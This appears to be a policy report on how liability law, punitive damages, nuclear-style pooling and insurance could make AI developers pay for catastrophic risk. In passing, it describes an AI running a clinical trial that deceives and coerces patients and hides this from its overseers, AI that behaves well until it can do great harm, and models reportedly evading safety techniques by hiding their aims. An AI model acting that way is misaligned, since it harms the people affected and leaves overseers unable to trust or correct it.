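| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Net assets were already in the hundreds of billions in 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably only with new investment | About $200bn in cash; $895bn of commitments | Yes |
| OpenAI | Unclear | $45bn cash burn in 2026; $750bn of commitments | Probably only with new investment |
| Mistral, Cohere | Probably not | Revenue was $100m or less in 2025 | Probably not |

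The figure for OpenAI's commitments, which run to 2030, comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

### Why victims cannot collect a company's market value

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.75tn at the end of their first day of trading. They fell below the $83 offer price within a week, and by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to two *Fortune* reports. The company's market value therefore rose from under $1.5tn to about $2.2tn in roughly two weeks, but Anthropic received almost none of that increase because investors were trading shares with one another.

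A court can take a company's assets but not its investors' shares. The company could sell new shares to pay a judgment, but buyers would pay only for the profits they still expected. Suppose a developer worth $1.75tn has $200bn in cash, so investors value its future business at $1.55tn. If a disaster cuts the value of that business to $500bn, the company could pay victims at most about $700bn, even if its existing shareholders lose everything.

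It might raise much less. Trout notes that AI startups' main assets are their algorithms and staff, and that employees in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. A bankruptcy court could give victims shares in the reorganised company, but those shares would be worth little if the staff had left or the government had banned its models.

A developer's computing contracts could reduce the victims' share further. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* explains that accident victims share a bankrupt company's assets with its other unsecured creditors. These often include suppliers whose contracts the company has broken. If a developer had $200bn and owed victims $500bn, the victims would receive 40 cents on the dollar. If suppliers claimed another $300bn, everyone would receive 25 cents. Suppliers would have smaller claims if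 they could rent the computers to someone else, but demand might be weak after an AI disaster.

Market value matters more for deterrence than for compensation. Shareholders who expect a disaster to destroy a $1.75tn company have $1.75tn to lose, however little of it would reach the victims. Trout criticises the standard judgment-proof model for counting a firm's current assets but not its future profits.

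He also doubts that ability to pay influences AI developers much. He guesses that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash against a major accident, because he thinks competition for a huge market affects their behavior more. This is an appeal to intuition, and the small drillers in Texas did change their behavior when the law gave them more to lose, though they were not competing for a market that investors valued in trillions.

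### From $20bn to a million deaths

US regulators value preventing one death at about $10m, according to *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview with a law professor. The table uses this figure to compare three sizes of harm with what two companies could pay.

| Harm | Equivalent number of deaths | Share a company with $1bn could pay | Share a company with $200bn could pay |
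|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 2,000 | 5% | 100% |
| $1tn | 100,000 | 0.1% | 20% |
| $10tn | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

A company with $200bn passes Trout's test but could pay only a fiftieth of the cost of a million deaths. Even shareholders with $2tn at stake could lose only a fifth of that cost.

Courts usually award less than $10m for a death. In almost every US state, relatives can sue for what they have lost and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Under a strict reading of these rules, a quick and painless human extinction would produce no damages. Weil doubts that a court would read the law so strictly, but he wants states to change it so that damages reflect the full loss.

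### Small and foreign developers

Mistral's revenue was about $30m a year when Trout wrote. Even if that figure has since grown tenfold, a $20bn judgment would equal about 67 years of revenue. A company this size may also be able to cause serious harm, because it can adapt a powerful model that someone else paid to train.

Victims may then be able to sue other companies. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, more than one may be liable. In most US states, a victim can collect the whole judgment from any of the liable companies, which can then seek a contribution from the others. This rule gives a large developer a reason to watch who adapts its models, provided courts would hold it liable too. But the rule adds little for the largest harms. Weil, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, estimates that it increases the largest harm that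 victims could be compensated for by less than a factor of ten.

A large developer might also use small companies to avoid liability. Texas oil companies sold old wells to buyers that could not afford to plug them, and a developer could likewise leave the riskiest uses of its models to customers with few assets.

Foreign developers may have money that courts cannot reach. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that judgments are hard to enforce against a developer with few assets in the country where it did the harm. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but elsewhere doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Liability would also do little if a government took over a developer, since governments are often immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to damages.

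### How an expected bailout weakens deterrence

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Shareholders who expect a rescue have less to lose.

Suppose a developer's owners have $200bn at stake, and a safety measure costing $1.5bn a year would reduce the annual risk of a $1tn disaster from 2% to 1%. The measure prevents $10bn of expected harm a year. It saves the owners an average of $2bn a year, so they buy it. If they think there is an even chance that the government would protect their investment, the average saving falls to $1bn a year and they don't buy it.

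As with the bank in Werle's example, the effect depends on what the company's managers and investors believe, even if the government has promised nothing. Large computing contracts may strengthen that belief, because a developer's failure would also hurt its suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $121bn to Google's cloud business alone, according to Rijo.

Government aid to victims does not weaken a company's reason to avoid disasters if the government then recovers the money from the company. Shareholders would also still have a reason to avoid disasters if a rescue kept the business running but wiped them out, though lenders who expected the government to repay them would have less reason to watch what the company did. Trout notes that the government would be judgment-proof too after a catastrophe that destroyed the state.

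### Weil's proposal: charge for the risk after a near miss

In the AXRP interview, Weil describes a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100bn. Its expected gain is $50bn. At $10m a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000tn, so a one-in-a-million chance of causing them is an expected loss of $80bn. Society should refuse the gamble because the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, but the developer could still expect to profit, since no court would exist after the catastrophe to make it pay.

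In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Some AI accidents will be near misses, which could easily have been catastrophes but do little enough harm that a company can compensate the victims. After a near miss, the court would award the victims ordinary damages for their losses, plus punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

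His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug then harms them. Nobody intended the deception, and a system willing to deceive its overseers might have done something much worse.

In an example from Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the trial injures 100 people, who lose $100,000 each, or $10m in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, one so large that no insurer or defendant could pay for the harm. Such a catastrophe would cost $1tn on average, so the expected harm is $2bn. This is divided among the victims as punitive damages, so each receives $20m on top of the $100,000. Weil suggests elsewhere that some of the punitive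 damages could go to someone other than the victims.

Victims must first establish that the developer is liable. Under a negligence rule, they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make the AI system reliably safe. Courts do not count leaving the system unbuilt as a precaution. Weil therefore wants strict liability for training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals, under the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities.

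Criminal law can also take into account harm that might have happened. Someone who tries to kill another person can receive a longer sentence than someone who inflicts the same injuries without intending to kill. The parallel with Weil's damages is only partial, because attempted murder requires intent and they would not.

### The formula

If a near miss has several victims, the court has to divide the punitive damages among them. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each victim

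S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where:

- S is the victim's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the victim's ordinary, compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm of the kind that courts can compensate.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it reduces the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
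- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial example, all the victims suffered the same kind of injury, so EP equals EA and the last fraction is 1. Each victim suffered 1% of the total harm and receives 1% of $2bn.

Suppose the same system also made billing errors that cost other people $10m, bringing total compensable harm to $20m. Preventing the deception would reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion, so EP is 1 for the trial's victims. Preventing billing errors would reduce it much less, so EP is 0.2 for their victims. The average, EA, is 0.6. The trial's victims share about $1,667m (half of $2bn, multiplied by 1/0.6), and the billing victims share about $333m. The total is still $2bn, but most of it now depends on the kind of failure that the developer most needs to prevent.

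The total also depends on what CT means. Weil defines it as expected harm but says the court can estimate it from the harm the system actually did. The two differ if the near miss might not have happened. Suppose the chance of the trial injuries was 50%. If the court uses the actual harm of $10m, the punitive damages total $2bn, so before deployment the developer expected to pay only $1bn for a $2bn risk. If it uses the expected harm of $5m, the damages double to $4bn and the developer's expected payment is the full $2bn, as Becker's rule requires. Weil awards only $2bn in his example, so the expected payment matches the risk only if a near miss was certain.

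### Catastrophes that give no warning

An AI system might behave well until it could do enormous harm, and then do it. Courts would have no earlier near miss to award damages for. In the interview, the host worries that the most capable systems might either be safe or get away with whatever they do.

Weil accepts that his proposal would not work for risks of this kind. But he argues that a developer that expects to pay for a near miss will take precautions in advance, so the prospect of damages can have an effect even if no near miss happens. He also argues that a system's danger may become apparent early because the system has narrow goals, plans only a short way ahead or attempts something ambitious and fails. Even if one system would give no warning, its developer might be unable to tell it apart from a similar system that would.

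The 2026 break-ins, which were dangerous but did little known harm, support the second point. But warnings could become rarer as models improve. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes its models as having become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims.

The formula also gives no punitive damages when a near miss hurts nobody. If staff stop an AI system a minute before it releases a dangerous virus, nobody is owed compensatory damages, so CP is zero. Yet the incident may provide more information about the risk than the clinical trial did. Several of the 2026 break-ins come close to being this kind of near miss.

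### Preventing the warning but not the catastrophe

A developer could respond to near-miss damages by preventing near misses, but this might not make catastrophes less likely. For instance, a filter that stops a model from deceiving trial patients might leave the model's underlying aims unchanged.

Suppose a filter costs $50m and reduces the chance of the clinical trial injuries from 50% to 5%, while the expected catastrophic harm stays at $2bn. If the court bases CT on actual harm, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $1bn to $100m, so the filter saves it $900m without reducing the expected catastrophic harm. If the court bases CT on expected harm, the award after a near miss rises from $4bn to $40bn, so expected punitive damages stay at $2bn. Basing CT on expected harm works only if the developer can pay $40bn and cannot rule out near misses entirely.

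Weil recognises the danger and replies that courts should give heavy weight to whether precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. But his formula compares each near miss with the average on this measure. If a system produces only one kind of near miss, its value (EP) equals the average (EA) and the weighting has no effect, even if preventing that kind of accident would not make the catastrophe less likely. The weighting changes who receives the money and which accidents cost the developer most, but not the total the developer pays.

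A court could multiply by EP alone, which is closer to how Weil describes the idea in an online comment. If EP were 0.2, the developer would save only a fifth as much by suppressing the near miss, but it would also pay for only a fifth of the catastrophic risk. Trout raises the related concern that courts may struggle to find small harms closely linked to the large ones.

Developers could also hide near misses, which victims may not notice. If disclosing an accident cost $2.01bn instead of $10m, a developer would have much more reason to keep quiet or stop looking for accidents. Arlen's argument supports a discount for self-reporting, which would ease this problem but also reduce what developers expect to pay for the risk. Weil's published formula has no such discount.

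### Estimating very small probabilities

To estimate N, Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and testing for each one. Evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe in that way, and the chance that it would do so if it were capable. If those chances were 10% and 2%, and the catastrophe would cost $1tn, this would add $2bn to N. The total is a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed some ways.

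Jurors would have to estimate the risk as it appeared at deployment and ignore the system's later failure. They may find that difficult when they have just heard how the system deceived its overseers.

The estimates could differ enormously. At $10m a life, a one-in-100-million chance of extinction is worth $800m, a one-in-a-million chance $80bn and a one-in-10,000 chance $8tn. Experts' estimates of the risk span a wider range than this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that estimate covers AI as a whole, and a jury would have to decide how much risk came from one company's decision to deploy one system.

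Trout expects courts' estimates to be inconsistent and to give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. A developer might decide that hiring good lawyers is a more reliable investment than safety research.

Weil replies that juries do not need to be accurate, because developers will expect to pay about the right amount as long as juries' errors are not biased in one direction. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing experts for both sides. He adds that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a regulator writing safety rules has to make that estimate before a failure has provided any evidence about the system.

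The reply that jury errors average out works only if the developer can pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $200bn, but half of juries would award $20bn and half $380bn. The average award is correct, but a developer with $200bn would pay $20bn in half the cases and all $200bn in the other half, an average of $110bn. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence even if juries are unbiased.

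The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of warning signs and a fixed formula that raises damages for each sign present. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that juries would still have to judge whether each sign was present. He would welcome a simpler formula if someone could find one that tracked the risk, and a legislature could make it binding.

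### Legal limits on punitive damages

US courts generally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, so most AI accidents probably would not qualify. The US Supreme Court's rough ceiling of ten times compensatory damages would also limit the awards. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the victims' losses. The ceiling would reduce them from $2bn to $100m, which is the expected loss from only a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1tn catastrophe.

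Weil replies that some precedents allow higher multiples. The best known is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10m on actual damages of $19,000, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But that harm would have fallen largely on the company that sued, while an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case.

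Weil thinks a statute would help. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness and warn developers that they would have to pay for catastrophic risks. This might address the constitutional concern about fair notice. It would not necessarily satisfy the constitutional limits on how large an award can be or whose harm it can reflect, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

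Polinsky and Shavell's case for basing punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability has not persuaded courts since 1998, and he does not expect to have more success. Legislatures that change injury law almost always do so to limit liability. He thinks the prospects would improve if lawmakers began seriously considering bans or pauses, because making companies pay for the risks they create is a milder step.

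### Awards that would bankrupt the developer

Even damages for a near miss can exceed what a developer can pay. In the AXRP interview, Weil acknowledges that the award would be too large to collect if the chance of catastrophe was as high as 50%, and says his proposal suits cases in which the chance was more like one in 100 or one in a million.

Whether those risks are small enough depends on the size of the catastrophe and the wealth of the company. The table shows the highest chance of each catastrophe at which two companies could pay the full damages, assuming a near miss is certain to happen first.

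| Catastrophe | Company with $1bn | Company with $200bn |
|---|---|---|
| $1tn of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| A million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 400,000 |

If the chance of a near miss was only 10%, the damages would have to be ten times larger, so the highest risk a developer could pay for in full would be ten times smaller. Even a very rich developer could then pay in full for a risk of extinction only if that risk was below one in four million.

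The proposal can still deter much more than ordinary liability when the award exceeds the developer's assets. For example, a company with $200bn in assets and a 5% chance of causing a million deaths expects to lose at most $10bn under ordinary liability, although the expected harm is $500bn. If it also has a 50% chance of a near miss, and the punitive damages for one would take all its assets, it expects to lose about $100bn. The expected loss is much larger because near misses are more likely than catastrophes.

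They do far less for a company with $1bn, which can never lose more than that. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for risks that insurers can't cover. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

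## Nuclear power's capped and pooled liability, and similar plans for AI

In the 1950s, American utilities that wanted to build nuclear plants had much the same problem as AI developers today. An accident could do more damage than a utility could pay for, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for an accident and ensures that money is available up to that limit. Several plans for AI reuse parts of the Act.

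### Who pays after a US reactor accident

The table shows who would pay if an accident at a plant with one reactor did $20bn of damage beyond the site. It is based on figures in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
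| Deferred premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158m per reactor | $15.0bn | $15.5bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75bn | $16.3bn |
| Remainder | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $3.7bn | $20bn |

A nuclear plant's operator must buy $500m of insurance, which cost an average of $1.1m in 2025 for a site with one reactor. The law requires as much insurance as private insurers will sell, according to the text published by OpenJurist.

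Reactor owners pay no deferred premiums until an accident happens. They then owe an equal share for each reactor of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Federal rules limit the annual instalments to about $25m per reactor, so collecting the full sum would take about seven years.

The industry owes nothing beyond $16.3bn for an accident, however careless the operator was. If damages exceed that amount, Congress has promised only to "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action is necessary, in the words of U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*.

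A federal court must approve a plan for ranking claims before payouts exceed 15% of the available money. This prevents early claimants from taking everything, the outcome Justice Kavanaugh worried about in the Purdue case.

The company that had the accident pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. If it owned one reactor, it would pay about $166m, or 1% of what the industry covers. A company with 20 reactors would pay about $3.3bn, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. Liability to the public therefore gives an operator little more reason to prevent an accident at its own reactor than at any other. Operators have stronger reasons to be careful, because an accident can destroy a valuable plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut an unsafe one.

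### Why the claims go to the operator

The operator's insurance and the industry's pool pay for the damage from a reactor accident, whoever is at fault, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse had been unwilling to supply reactors if one design error or faulty valve could bankrupt them.

Channelling also makes better use of scarce insurance. Suppose insurers will risk no more than $500m on any one accident, and ten companies involved in a plant each need a policy. Separate policies would give each company $50m of cover, while a single policy for all ten would make the full $500m available whichever company was at fault. But channelling gives suppliers less reason to be careful.

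Trout wants AI developers to bear all the liability for catastrophes in a similar way, because he thinks they can prevent them most cheaply. But under exclusive liability, a customer who caused a catastrophe by connecting a model to a power grid without safeguards would owe the victims nothing, so the developer would have to control how customers used its models.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

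In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140m available to compensate the public. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, when claims and legal costs had reached about $71m.

The accident therefore did not trigger the deferred premiums, and no accident has since. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1bn, many times what insurers paid to the public. The NRC responded by requiring operators to insure against on-site damage as well. The minimum coverage is now $1.06bn.

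Japanese law, by contrast, made the operator alone liable for an accident, regardless of fault and without limit, but required financial security of only ¥120bn per site (about $1.5bn in 2011). In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), soon faced claims far larger than it could pay.

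The law exempted operators from liability for exceptionally severe natural disasters, but the government refused to apply the exemption. It also kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy, where the company's bondholders would have ranked ahead of victims. Instead, parliament created a public corporation that raised money with government backing and gave it to TEPCO to compensate victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the money through annual contributions. In 2012 the state put ¥1tn into TEPCO and took majority control.

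TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10tn in compensation, over 80 times the required security. At any exchange rate since 2011, that is more than three times what the American pool could provide. Unlimited liability helped victims only because the state advanced the money. TEPCO's shareholders lost much, but not all, of their investment, and its lenders were repaid. Other operators had to help pay for an accident they did not cause, under a scheme created after they built their plants.

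In a shareholder suit, the Tokyo District Court also ordered four former TEPCO executives in 2022 to pay the company about ¥13tn, more than any individual could have paid. An appeals court overturned the order in 2025.

### Whether the American cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call the cap an unjustified subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of a major accident and distorts energy markets. Supporters of the act reply that it gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all. The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes both positions.

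Both can be right, because the Act affects victims and operators differently. Suppose an accident does $100bn of damage and the operator has one reactor and $5bn in assets. Without the Act or insurance, victims could collect at most $5bn. Under the Act they would collect $16.3bn, but the operator would pay only $166m of its own money, rather than up to $5bn.

The value of the subsidy depends on how often such accidents happen. Only two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have clearly done more than $16bn of damage in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At that rate, the expected cost of the uncovered $84bn would be $8.4m per reactor each year, several times the insurance premium. If American reactors are a hundred times safer, the expected cost would be $84,000. Some of this cost would fall on victims even without the Act, because the operator would go bankrupt.

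Price-Anderson's cap suits companies that could pay little anyway, but it would be a much worse bargain with a rich AI developer. A company with $200bn could pay for the whole $100bn accident, so a limit of $16.3bn would reduce both the victims' compensation and the company's reason to prevent the accident.

### Operators that inspect each other

The Three Mile Island accident also harmed other operators, because regulators required costly changes at their plants and public opposition grew. By the end of 1979, American operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, considers the grades when it sets premiums for covering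 damage to the plants.

INPO has sometimes put heavy pressure on its members. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the utility's directors that senior management was responsible, and the company's top executives soon left. But INPO's criticism carried more weight because the regulator had already closed the plant.

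Nuclear operators probably founded INPO more out of fear of stricter regulation and lost public support than because of shared liability. Congress had introduced deferred premiums in 1975, but they were at most $5m per reactor, and operators began inspecting each other only after the accident four years later. Most utilities also had a local monopoly at the time, so they could show other companies how their plants worked without losing customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete directly and guard their methods.

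### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes to give AI developers a financial reason to watch each other. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the rest of the industry would have to pay the remainder. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman bases the plan on the guaranty funds that American states run, through which solvent insurers cover a bankrupt insurer's claims.

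Suppose developer A has $50bn and causes $200bn of harm. Three other developers must cover the remaining $150bn.

| Developer | Share of the remainder | Owes | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (caused the harm) | None | $200bn | $50bn |
| B | 50% | $75bn | $75bn |
| C | 30% | $45bn | $45bn |
| D | 20% | $30bn | $10bn |

Victims receive $180bn instead of $50bn. The other $20bn stays unpaid unless B and C also cover D's shortfall.

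Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and A could halve that risk with safety measures that cost $600m a year and prevent $1bn of expected harm. Under ordinary liability, the measures would save A only $250m, so A would not buy them. Under Friedman's plan, they would also save the other three developers a total of $650m, so those developers would gain by paying part of A's bill or by pressing A to take the measures.

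Each of the three companies would rather the other two paid, and company A might not let competitors examine its models. Friedman expects the companies to sign safety agreements, share tools for controlling AI systems and hire outside auditors. He suggests that the law explicitly exempt such cooperation from antitrust rules. Developers could also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

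Sharing the cost could create moral hazard. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company use up its own money first. Company A then loses $50bn with or without the plan, so the plan does not weaken its reason to be careful.

He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse might make everyone less safe, perhaps because it was close to a major safety breakthrough or because a less careful competitor might acquire its staff and technology. The others could then lend it money instead of waiting for it to fail. This would be risky because almost any failing developer could argue it was too important to lose. Managers who expected to qualify would have less to fear, like the bankers in Werle's example.

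Careful companies could also pay for careless ones. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how large a developer is, not how well it tests its models. If C spent heavily on safety and D spent almost nothing, C would still owe more than D because it was larger. To reward safer companies, as Friedman intends, the formula would have to include the quality of their precautions, which is much harder to measure.

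Price-Anderson protects careful operators by limiting what each one can owe. If Friedman's plan had a limit of $10bn per developer, C would survive easily, but victims in the example would collect only $80bn. The nuclear pool can have a low limit because it has 95 reactors to draw on, while only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. Those companies might also have less money when they had to pay, if customers or governments turned against AI after the disaster.

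The plan also has no effect unless courts hold the first company liable. Friedman acknowledges this and suggests combining his plan with changes to liability law. The plan could likewise start only after any insurance had paid out.

### Insurers' exclusions

Most of the insurance that now covers AI agents does so unintentionally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the risk mainly falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it. Insurers call this silent coverage.

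Some insurers are now removing cover for AI. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard policy wording that Verisk, an insurance data company, supplies to many American insurers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers normally encourage companies to adopt safer practices by offering lower premiums, an incentive that companies lose if they cannot buy cover.

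Insurers have good reason to worry about AI, because ordinary insurance relies on most policyholders not having an accident in the same year. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents too, but the Price-Anderson system compensates the victims. No comparable system covers the harm that AI exclusions leave uninsured, so if the company at fault cannot pay, its victims bear the loss.

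Insurers can also withdraw suddenly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. The US government later agreed to share terrorism losses with insurers. Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster, and estimate that about $100bn in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown.

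They think that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry collected incident data and agreed on standards. For the worst risks, they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. Several of the contributors work for insurers or brokers, which would gain from a larger market.

### A narrow insurance requirement

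In his 2025 article, Trout argues that AI developers should be required to insure only against catastrophes that other policies usually exclude, not against every kind of harm. Customers already punish developers for everyday product failures, so insurers would add little by covering those. He would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to provide the catastrophe cover. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses only to insure itself, because they would leave the developer monitoring itself.

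A single insurer would have more reason to fund safety research than competing insurers would. Suppose a new testing method costs $50m to develop and would prevent $100m of claims across the industry. An insurer with a quarter of the market would save only $25m, so it would not pay for the research. An insurer that covered every developer would save the full $100m. It would also have no competitor to undercut it by charging too little or asking developers fewer questions. If the insurer were a mutual, the developers would own it, so it would have little reason to exploit its monopoly.

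Trout also expects insurance to offset founders' overconfidence and the pressure of competition. The arrangement resembles the one in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited are each the only provider of their kind of coverage.

However, the insurer's losses are capped. With a $20bn policy, it would lose as much in a $20bn disaster as in a $1tn one. It would have a financial reason to make both less likely, but none to keep the first from growing into the second, like the ship owner who bought radar but no lifeboats. A mutual's members would also control their own inspector, and they might resist strict inspections. INPO had the same weakness, but a regulator backed it.

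Catastrophe bonds could add money from outside the industry. Investors buy a bond and earn interest, but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Because investors pay in advance, victims' compensation does not depend on anyone staying solvent. If investors lent $1bn and put the chance of disaster at 2% a year, they would want at least $20m a year on top of normal interest. A developer that convinced them it had halved the risk could save $10m a year.

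Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes seldom coincide with a fall in share prices. An AI disaster might well cause such a fall, so investors would probably demand a higher return. The bond also needs a clear definition of the disaster, which is easier to write for a hurricane, because wind speed can be measured, than for harm by an AI system.

### The state as insurer of last resort

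No insurer or bond could cover a catastrophe costing tens of trillions of dollars. In 2024 Trout proposed that the government take on the risk and charge developers in advance, through a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The government would estimate the cost of various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each one was. If the experts put the chance of a $1tn disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $1bn.

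Unlike damages, the fee does not depend on anyone surviving to collect it, so it works even for risks of human extinction, as long as the risk estimate is reasonable. Developers would have a reason to understate the risks, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

He would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of experts say that a risk exceeds 1%, but experts on average expected only 15% to say so, that answer would earn a reward. If most other people answer honestly, the best way to earn money is to answer honestly too.

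Part of the revenue would support safety research. Developers would choose projects to fund, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project given $1m by each of four developers would receive $16m in total, including $12m from the government, while a project given $4m by one developer would receive no government money.

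Government cover can fail to reward safety, as it did for nuclear plants. In 1957 private insurers would provide only $60m per plant, so the government promised a further $500m and charged operators a fee. Trout points out that the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could lower it by building a smaller reactor but not by running one more safely.

Trout's own plan could repeat this mistake. He recommends basing fees on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, and his sample survey question asks about the risk from a model of a given size. Unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one. Paying fees before training also gives developers no immediate reason to keep monitoring a model after release, although a poor record could raise their next fee. Trout acknowledges that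 both the survey method and the funding formula need further testing.

### The warning from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the history of cybersecurity that liability and insurance are unlikely to do much for AI safety.

Cyber insurers had a strong reason to prevent hacking, since they paid for much of the damage. But they competed for customers, often relied on questionnaires to judge how secure a company was, and had little evidence about which precautions worked. Lawyers for hacked companies often made that evidence scarcer by telling investigators not to write a full report, because people suing the company might obtain it. Trout lists similar failures in other kinds of insurance, such as setting prices too low to win business and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide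 information.

His single insurer would avoid some of these problems. It would have only a few large clients, so it could afford to send engineers to each, and it would not need to compete on price. But developers' lawyers would still worry about written evidence. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which makes operators more open with inspectors but leaves the public unable to judge the results. The same conflict arose over the monitor's report on HSBC.

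AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. If an insurer inspected an AI developer every two years, as INPO inspects nuclear plants, it would find much more capable models each time. The nuclear record is therefore encouraging about inspection by peers and insurers, but only where there is a strong regulator and the technology is fairly stable.

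### Who would pay under the proposed laws

Lawmakers have proposed very different answers to the question of who should bear the cost of an AI catastrophe. The table compares them.

| Proposal | Who pays | Limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Victims, if the developer meets certain conditions | A protected developer owes nothing | In a Senate committee; last recorded action in May |
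| Illinois SB 3261 | Developers pay fines to the state; existing law decides who compensates victims | Fines of up to $1m per violation | In a Senate committee; last recorded action in May |
| CLAIM Act | Developers whose agents harm third parties | The developer's assets, unless Congress adds insurance or a cap | Discussion draft |
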